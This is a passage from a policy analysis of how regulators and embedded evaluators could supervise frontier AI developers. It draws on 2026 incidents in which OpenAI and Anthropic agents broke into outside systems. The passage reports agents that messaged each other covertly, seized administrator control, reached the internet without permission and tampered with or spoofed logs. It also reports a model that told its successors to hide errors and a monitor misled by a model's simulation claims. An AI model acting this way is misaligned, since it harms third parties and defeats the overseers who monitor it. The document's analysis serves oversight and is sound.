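Even when a review of this kind is well run, officials learn about the model but not the company, and the review comes too late to cover earlier internal use. De Mooy adds that testing models one at a time misses dangers that arise when many agents share tools, data and permissions. State officials may also learn little from the process, because the administration reportedly told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments.

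Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which places more responsibility on the companies themselves. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives no official a right to see an auditor's findings or to order a company to act on them.

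Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, order a company to answer written questions even when the FTC doesn't suspect an offence, and to hand over documents in an investigation. This gives it a much stronger right to information than the state offices that receive incident reports. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

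But the FTC's authority rests mainly on whether a company has deceived people, treated them unfairly or harmed competition. It could investigate whether a developer's public claims about its safeguards were true, including any promises to follow the Accord. It would have more trouble acting against a developer that described a dangerous practice honestly. If the FTC finds a violation, it can seek a settlement that binds the company for up to 20 years and requires regular outside assessments, as it has done in privacy cases. Such a settlement would come closer to continuing supervision than anything now in federal AI policy, but it would begin only after a violation.

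Congress has considered broader measures, including two bills that De Mooy describes. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it.

### Britain's data protection regulator

Britain has no law written for frontier AI developers, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has supervised many of them. In 2025 the ICO set up a supervision programme for eleven developers of foundation models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many tasks. It chose the developers based on their likelihood of breaking the law, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data.

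The ICO wanted to know how these companies justified using personal data and what they told people about it. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports significant gaps in the assessments of "legitimate interests", in which a company that uses personal data without consent must weigh its reasons against the interests of the people concerned. It also reports significant gaps in transparency and in the handling of special category data, such as information about health or religion, which the law protects more strictly. The ICO also considered whether a trained model can itself contain personal data.

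When the ICO published its results on 8 October 2026, ten companies had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes included clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises.

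This result is encouraging for supervision because a fairly small national regulator obtained commitments from American, Canadian and Chinese companies, mostly without formal action. But the total of ten includes promises as well as finished changes, and nobody knows how many changes the companies would have made anyway. The companies also knew that the ICO had enforcement powers. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can demand information, inspect a company, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An office without these powers, like California's, shouldn't expect the same response.

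The eleventh company was X.AI. The ICO paused its supervision of the company after opening a formal investigation into Grok, X.AI's AI system, and that investigation was still going on in October. The ICO therefore stopped its ordinary conversations with the one company it had decided to investigate. The AI Office faces the same conflict between friendly talks and enforcement.

Through the programme, the ICO also concluded that current ways of training foundation models are technically hard to reconcile with parts of data protection law, and raised this with the government. A regulator that only checked forms might have recorded ten separate failures without seeing that the companies had the same problem.

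This reveals little about catastrophic risk. A model trained only on chemistry textbooks might raise few data protection questions and still help someone make a nerve agent, and a harmless program for sorting hospital letters could seriously breach data protection law. The ICO also chose its companies partly by market share and training data, not by how dangerous their models might become. Its findings can show that a company answers questions and keeps promises, which is useful, but not whether the company's safeguards would stop a disaster.

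The ICO's newer enquiries are closer to that subject. It has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or got into outside systems. It wants to know what risk assessments and safeguards the developers and their testing partners had in place. It has also asked the public to submit evidence on agents by 20 November 2026, to help it write guidance and a statutory code.

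The ICO's authority still depends on personal data. An agent that broke into a power company's control system without touching anyone's personal details could be far more dangerous than one that copied a mailing list, but the ICO might have no legal grounds to pursue the case.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge that the ICO lacks. It is a research body inside the British government's technology department, and it tests what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. In 2024, it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

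The institute gets access through agreements with developers, which can decide what to share and when. It is not a regulator, and no law lets it demand a model, question a company's staff, delay a release or impose a fine. It can tell a company that a safeguard is weak, and it can warn ministers, but ministers have no frontier AI law that would let them order the company to fix it.

Because the institute can't punish companies, a company may give it access to its best engineers and a less restricted version of its model. The institute can also hire researchers who wouldn't apply for a job in enforcement. But the arrangement works only while developers want the tests. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could offer less time or an older version of the model, and the institute could do little except complain.

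The table compares these arrangements with the four instruments of supervision. The entries for New York and Illinois include duties that start in 2027 or 2028.

| Regime | Standing meetings | Named supervisor | Information requests | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | None | No duty to answer | Critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | None, but companies name three contacts | Possible through new reporting rules | Critical incidents within 72 hours |
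| Illinois, SB 315 | None | None | Mainly through a yearly private audit | Critical incidents within 72 hours |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | None | About auditors, not developers | None |
| Federal pre-release review | Informal contact | Not public | Voluntary access to models | None |
| White House Accord | None | None | No legal right | None |
| FTC inquiry | None | None | Binding | Only what the FTC demands |
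| ICO programme | Contact during the programme | One programme for all companies | Binding if necessary, on personal data | Personal data breaches |
| AI Security Institute | By agreement | None with legal authority | Voluntary | None required |

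## How do evaluators working inside AI companies differ from supervisors?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company under an agreement with it. Like the AI Security Institute, they see what the company agrees to show them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to letting in such a team. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

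Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Dario Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He also wants developers to agree to slow down together, and they would need a way to verify that their rivals were complying.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place among a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The banking comparison is accurate about where evaluators work and much of what they read, but less accurate about who chooses them and what they can do about a problem.

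### METR at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how they might escape human control. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

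METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason not to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

Evaluators didn't get these terms easily. Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

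Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level, where evaluators would receive more information and could publish without approval but wouldn't have METR's access to internal systems.

METR claims to take no money from AI companies, although an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, acknowledges that companies had given it free computing credits. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That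 connection is reasonable to disclose, but it doesn't show that METR is lenient, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work.

The same article says Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. A sum that large presumably covers much more than evaluation, and it would give Accenture a much more direct reason than METR has to keep Anthropic happy.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

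On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Goodfire studies what happens inside them, and Transluce evaluates their behaviour. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give each organisation a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

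| Evaluator | Team and duration | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, no reported end date | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff, with three exclusions | Own assessments, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
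| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Problems that appear during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | Findings, with redactions |

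In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI selected the training run, but METR may choose what to investigate within it. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a separate test of its monitoring.

Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

- Training did not reward it.
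- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these claims would be very reassuring alone. A model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test, so Apollo also needs to know what the model did during ordinary work inside OpenAI. But finding no misbehaviour there means little if the monitors would have missed it.

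Press accounts of the OpenAI agreements don't mention fees. Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, so Goodfire may value its independence.

### Is this the access that Altman promised?

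Many researchers said OpenAI's new safety program wasn't enough. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise".

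OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who believes that managers ignored a warning might therefore decide not to talk to Apollo, because the company would know about the conversation. Bank supervisors compare several people's answers to the same question, which is harder for Apollo to do when OpenAI chooses the employees.

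Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

OpenAI can also withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the same document can be both a trade secret and evidence of a serious risk, and outsiders can't easily tell why the company withheld it.

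Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work partly makes up for this. If OpenAI withholds important training records, Apollo can tell readers that it could not rule out a particular problem. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers this right essential but still thinks a fully independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has.

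METR's task at OpenAI is also smaller than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

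OpenAI answered, correctly, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. A four-month pilot is a sensible way to learn what works. But Altman had set a standard himself in September, and Anthropic's agreement with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement showed that much broader access was practical.

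Anthropic's agreement also has gaps. In December, Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers were doing something good but had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised. He thinks the need to protect intellectual property made the promise harder to keep than it first looked.

### Why start before the model is finished?

Developers used to bring in outside evaluators mostly late in development. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. Apollo and other researchers argue that this is too late, because the company may already have used the model internally for months and the final version may not show what happened during training.

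For example, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If later training had stopped the model from writing such instructions but left it just as willing to hide errors, someone who tested only the finished model might have seen nothing wrong. An evaluator with the training records could have seen the instructions and looked for other signs of the same behaviour.

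Training records also help evaluators interpret a good test result. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has explained that evaluators need these records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. If so, a good score might mean only that the model had learned the test.

But evaluators may not have time to read all the records they can access. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A four-month stay allows more careful work, though there will be more records to read as the company uses more agents.

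### How evaluators compare with bank supervisors

The most obvious difference is team size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important areas unexamined. The New York Fed's teams for the largest banks were more than three times as large as a six-person team. Anthropic is much smaller than those banks, so six evaluators can cover more of it, but they also have to design and run their own experiments.

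The source of their pay only partly distinguishes evaluators from supervisors. Many bank supervisors work for agencies that charge the banks fees, while the evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It matters more that a bank can't use the fee to negotiate a gentler examination or give the work to somebody else.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. No law requires an AI developer to keep an evaluator, so METR or Apollo could lose access after a harsh report. The prospect of bad publicity might deter a company from expelling a well-known evaluator in the middle of an investigation, but the company could more easily let an agreement expire and choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

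American law also bars senior examiners from working for a large bank for a year after they leave the team that supervised it. No similar law covers embedded evaluators, and AI developers are an obvious next employer for many of them. A contract could impose the same waiting period.

Evaluators' and supervisors' rights to information differ most when a company doesn't want to share it. A bank supervisor can legally require a bank to hand over a document, while an evaluator can only rely on its agreement with the company and complain publicly if the company refuses. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. If Anthropic gave METR its lawyers' advice, for example, Anthropic might have to disclose that advice in a later lawsuit. American law lets banks show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, and Congress could extend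 the same protection to AI developers and their supervisors.

If a bank ignores a concern, its supervisor can escalate it, eventually to a public order. An evaluator inside an AI company can take the problem to more senior managers and then publish it. Publication can be powerful because customers, investors and regulators can all react to it, whereas most findings by bank supervisors stay secret. But it is a poor way to handle a flawed safeguard, because attackers could exploit the flaw before the company repairs it. Evaluators should have a contractual right to report such flaws confidentially to a regulator, for example the AI Office.

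### Who could order a company to stop?

Neither METR nor Apollo can halt a training run or delay a release, which is Rosenbacke and colleagues' main objection to relying on evaluators. In their view, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the activity in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act.

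Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outsiders, in stages, the power to stop a developer's work. The developer would start by publishing the names of the people who can stop it, which requires no one else's agreement. A contract would later give an outside supervisor the same power, and a law would eventually make the arrangement binding. They say the supervisor should be independent of the company, even when working in its building, and that the company should not pay the supervisor. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement before legislators made it compulsory.

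A contract could let METR pause a training run for 72 hours if the monitoring failed. The company couldn't overrule METR just because a deadline was close, and both sides could rehearse the pause beforehand. But the company could still decline to renew the contract, and it might prefer evaluators who were unlikely to use the power. METR would have to answer for expensive mistakes, and might later have to judge whether its own decision had been right.

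Agreeing on the triggers in advance would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a fixed level, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic. That would work for a measurable failure, such as a monitor that has stopped recording, but less well for an evaluator's suspicion that a model is concealing its intentions.

A better solution is to let evaluators investigate and public officials give the orders. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework is close to this. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators and would let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

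The weakness in the June framework is that the developer still hires the evaluator. Two of ARI's proposals would help. The government would choose one of the verifiers, and the agency would keep enough expertise to check the verifiers' work.

### What evaluators can offer now

Evaluators can offer technical skill that most regulators lack. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. An official without research experience might have accepted the survey as proof, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

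Evaluators working inside AI companies can also get early access to models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each company a private report and then published a joint one, after the companies approved what non-public information it could include. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, much like a horizontal review of banks. The AI Office could demand similar access to a model under Article 92, but it would need a specific justification each time.

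Companies may be more open with evaluators, as with the AI Security Institute, because neither can fine them. Regulators can still use what evaluators learn. If METR reports that a company's monitoring missed a certain kind of misbehaviour, the AI Office can ask every other developer about the same weakness. This would spare the AI Office's small staff much of the technical work, unless the company had redacted the details that made the finding useful.

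By early December 2026, the embedded programmes had produced little that outsiders could judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarised one verdict by saying that METR questioned the methods of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin. Even if the four-month pilot started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, it would not end until mid-March 2027.

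## What would meetings and information requests have shown about the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies later published detailed timelines, so we can test supervision against real events. Suppose that on 30 June 2026 an official had met each company, asked it in writing for "all known incidents" and demanded its raw logs. Nobody did this, so although the dates are on record, we can only infer what each step would have revealed.

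| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | One incident in January, three from April onwards |
| First sign inside the company | About 26 May | The August review | 23 July |
| Company recognises what happened | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July for the first three |
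| Publication | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July, then September for the fourth |

### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face came in July, but OpenAI traced its origins to the spring. On 12 May, agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that was only supposed to give them software. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access.

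On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control, so they rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.

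Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert led its staff to a set of Hugging Face credentials. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. Officials say that it also gave the European Commission advance notice.

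A meeting on 30 June could have revealed the warnings, though not the attack, which hadn't happened yet. Whether it did would have depended on who attended. The heads of incident response would probably have had nothing to report, since they still didn't know about the message board in early July. The engineers running the agents might have mentioned it if an official had asked whether they had seen anything unusual. The official would then have had to recognise its importance, which OpenAI's on-call staff had failed to do. But an outsider who heard about the May activity from one team and the June alert from another could have asked whether they were connected.

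A request for "all known incidents" would probably have returned less. OpenAI did not open a formal security incident for the compromised server until 5 July. A lawyer answering on 30 June could honestly have left out the May observation as odd behaviour in training, and might have listed the June alert as a closed matter. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and is writing rules on what staff must escalate.

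The logs contained all of the warnings. OpenAI reconstructed many of them to the minute, but it did so after the attack, when it knew which server to look at and what the agents had been trying to do.

Asking OpenAI which of its agents it monitored might have worked better than any of these questions. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on the coding agents its staff used, not on research workloads, and the company could presumably have said so in June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Estimates made with hindsight tend to be generous, but a question about coverage could still have revealed the gap.

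### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four Australian government systems that the model reached.

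OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The delay was therefore

55 days before OpenAI had recorded the breach + 29 days afterwards = 84 days

A strict duty to report immediately would have removed only about a third of it. For the rest, the problem had left a record but no one at the company had noticed, which is the second step of the five-step test.

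On 30 June, an honest OpenAI would have had nothing to report in a meeting or in reply to an information request, because it didn't yet know about the breach. The Australian government couldn't have alerted OpenAI, because the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The raw logs would have included the breach among billions of runs. A request for known incidents in late August would have been much more likely to reveal the breach, since OpenAI knew about it by then.

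Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Marles's account doesn't establish that Altman knew about the breach, or that anyone asked him about it. Still, this is the closest these cases come to a test of whether friendly high-level meetings reveal incidents, and this meeting did not. An official who saw the security team every week would have had a better chance of learning about the breach.

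The government also couldn't have relied on what OpenAI published. On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach didn't appear to be among them. The framework has a slower track for cases that affect a third party.

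The message also travelled slowly inside the government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear until 19 September. An official at Services Australia explained that day that the agency had focused on the incident as a cybersecurity problem. That was natural for a cybersecurity team, but it meant that nobody treated the email as news about AI for more than a week.

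A named supervisor would have helped most here. OpenAI would have known whom to call, and that person would have had reason to ask what else the agent had done.

### Anthropic's evaluation runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the review had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, although it still hadn't reached one of them when it published on 30 July, and the other two hadn't noticed anything.

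The models were supposed to be attacking fictional companies in a sealed environment built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the environment had it.

The review had missed the transcripts from one set of runs. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic realised that these runs had also had internet access, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. So for part of that summer, Anthropic could have answered a question about incidents by honestly reporting all three it knew of, and still have missed one.

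If an official had asked about incidents at a meeting on 30 June, Anthropic would have honestly reported none, because nobody at the company knew that at least two of the four had already happened. The official could also have asked how Anthropic had checked that its test environments were sealed. Anthropic later concluded that careful checks of the internet connections before the evaluations began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

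Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found three incidents in about a day. If a supervisor had heard in June about OpenAI's agents getting online, it could have asked every other developer to run the same check. Anthropic might then have found some of its incidents weeks earlier. That is speculation, but passing a warning from one company to the others looks more valuable than anything the supervisor could have learned from Anthropic alone.

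| Case | Meeting on 30 June | "All known incidents" | Raw logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Perhaps the warnings, from engineers | Perhaps one closed alert | The warnings, but not the July attack |
| Medicare | Nothing | Nothing | The breach, among billions of runs |
| Anthropic | Nothing about the incidents | Nothing | At least two incidents |

### Why a random sample of logs fails

The last column of the table looks the most promising, until someone has to read the logs. Suppose that 4 transcripts out of 141,000 matter and a supervisor reads 1,000 chosen at random. Each important transcript has a chance of 1,000 in 141,000 of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

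1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,000)⁴ ≈ 0.03

or 3%. To have a 95% chance, the supervisor must read a fraction *f* of the transcripts such that

1 − (1 − *f*)⁴ = 0.95

which gives *f* ≈ 0.53, or roughly 74,000 transcripts. At half an hour each, that is 37,000 hours of reading, about 20 years of work for one person. Half an hour is probably optimistic, since each of the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of work by the model.

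The calculation assumes that every transcript is equally likely to be sampled, that exactly four are important, and that a reader always recognises an important one. Each of these assumptions could be wrong. If readers recognised an important transcript only half the time, and their mistakes were independent, reading all 141,000 would still leave a 6% chance of missing all four.

The figure of four is also a simplification. Anthropic's three original incidents involved six runs, because one model attacked the same company in four of them. With six important transcripts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance requires reading 39% of the transcripts. A 95% chance of finding all three incidents would require reading about 97%, because two of the incidents left only one transcript each. The January incident was not in this set of transcripts, so no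 sample from it would have found that incident.

Random samples are good at finding common problems. If 1% of transcripts had a fault, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some of the faulty ones. A supervisor could reasonably use random samples to check whether a company's logs are complete, or how often test environments have internet access they shouldn't have.

### Searching for something in particular

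A targeted search does better because reviewers have a reason to set aside most of the logs. A model can't break into an outside company without contacting it, so reviewers can leave transcripts with no sign of internet access until last.

Anthropic did this after it found the fourth incident. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and scanned them for signs such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that had them, just under 2% of the total. The search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of the seven runs involved.

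Whether a search finds an incident depends on the reason for excluding some runs. Anthropic's July search failed because it wrongly excluded a set of runs that had internet access. A search for internet access would also miss a model that sabotaged its developer's code without going online.

The automated reader can make mistakes too. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the original three incidents, those designed to review a model's reasoning after the event missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The logs themselves may also be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It reports that agents in the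 Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined were spoofed.

Supervisors can test a search without repeating it by planting a few transcripts of known misbehaviour and checking how many it finds. They can also read a random sample of what the search excluded. This won't find a one-in-a-million case, but it may reveal that a whole category of runs is missing or misfiled.

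None of this works unless the company keeps its logs. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts.

### How to word a request

Asking a company for "all known incidents" is a poor question because the company can report less by not looking, and can decide for itself what counts as an incident. On 30 June, a company that had searched everything and one that had searched nothing would have given almost the same reply.

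A better request would ask:

- Which searches have you made since 1 January for agents that used systems without permission? Give the date, method and number of transcripts for each.
- Which models, test environments, partners and dates did the searches leave out, and why?
- How many planted or previously known cases did each search catch, and how many did it miss?
- Which alerts and strange observations has nobody explained? Which did staff explain and close, even though an agent had gone beyond its permitted tools?
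- What do you conclude, and how confident are you?

In June, Anthropic would presumably have had to answer that it had not done such a search of its evaluations, and OpenAI might have had to say the same. An official can act on that answer, for example by asking for a search within two weeks.

Asking what a search left out would have been useful in July, but it might not have worked. Anthropic might have replied that it had excluded some runs because they had no internet access, and an official would still have had to ask how it knew that.

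The question about closed alerts matters because OpenAI's staff had an explanation for the 27 June alert. If a regulator had asked only for unresolved anomalies, the company could fairly have left that alert out.

The supervisor should also choose the dates and activities that a request covers. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI set the period for METR and Redwood's review as 7 to 13 July, which left the warnings of May and June outside the review's main focus. The AI Office's August requests covered, among other things, how developers monitor the use of their models after release. All the incidents described here happened during training or testing, so a company could have answered that part of the request fully without mentioning any of them.

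Companies should still give regulators their conclusions, but make clear that these may change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After further analysis of the same runs, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. An official who relied only on the July explanation would have misunderstood the cause.

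Anthropic blamed this partly on its wish to disclose quickly. In Australia, OpenAI instead waited until it could give a detailed account. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Anthropic's mistake was the better one, because the organisations it warned could start repairs within days, whereas the Medicare portal stayed online for more than a month after OpenAI had recorded the breach. Regulators should therefore request a short preliminary answer within a few days and a fuller one later, and require the developer to correct any errors in either.

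A better-worded request can bring in too much information. A large developer's systems may produce thousands of odd observations a week, and a supervisor who receives all of them learns very little. It helps if the company already keeps an orderly record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers. A supervisor could then ask for the log and choose a few entries to pursue.

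Companies may also search less if each discovery brings an investigation, a lawsuit or a bad headline. Anthropic searched without being told to, found four incidents and received far more criticism than a company that had never checked. Asking every developer about its searches reduces this unfairness, because those that haven't searched would be embarrassed to admit it. A regulator with the legal power could also require all developers to run the same search over the same period.

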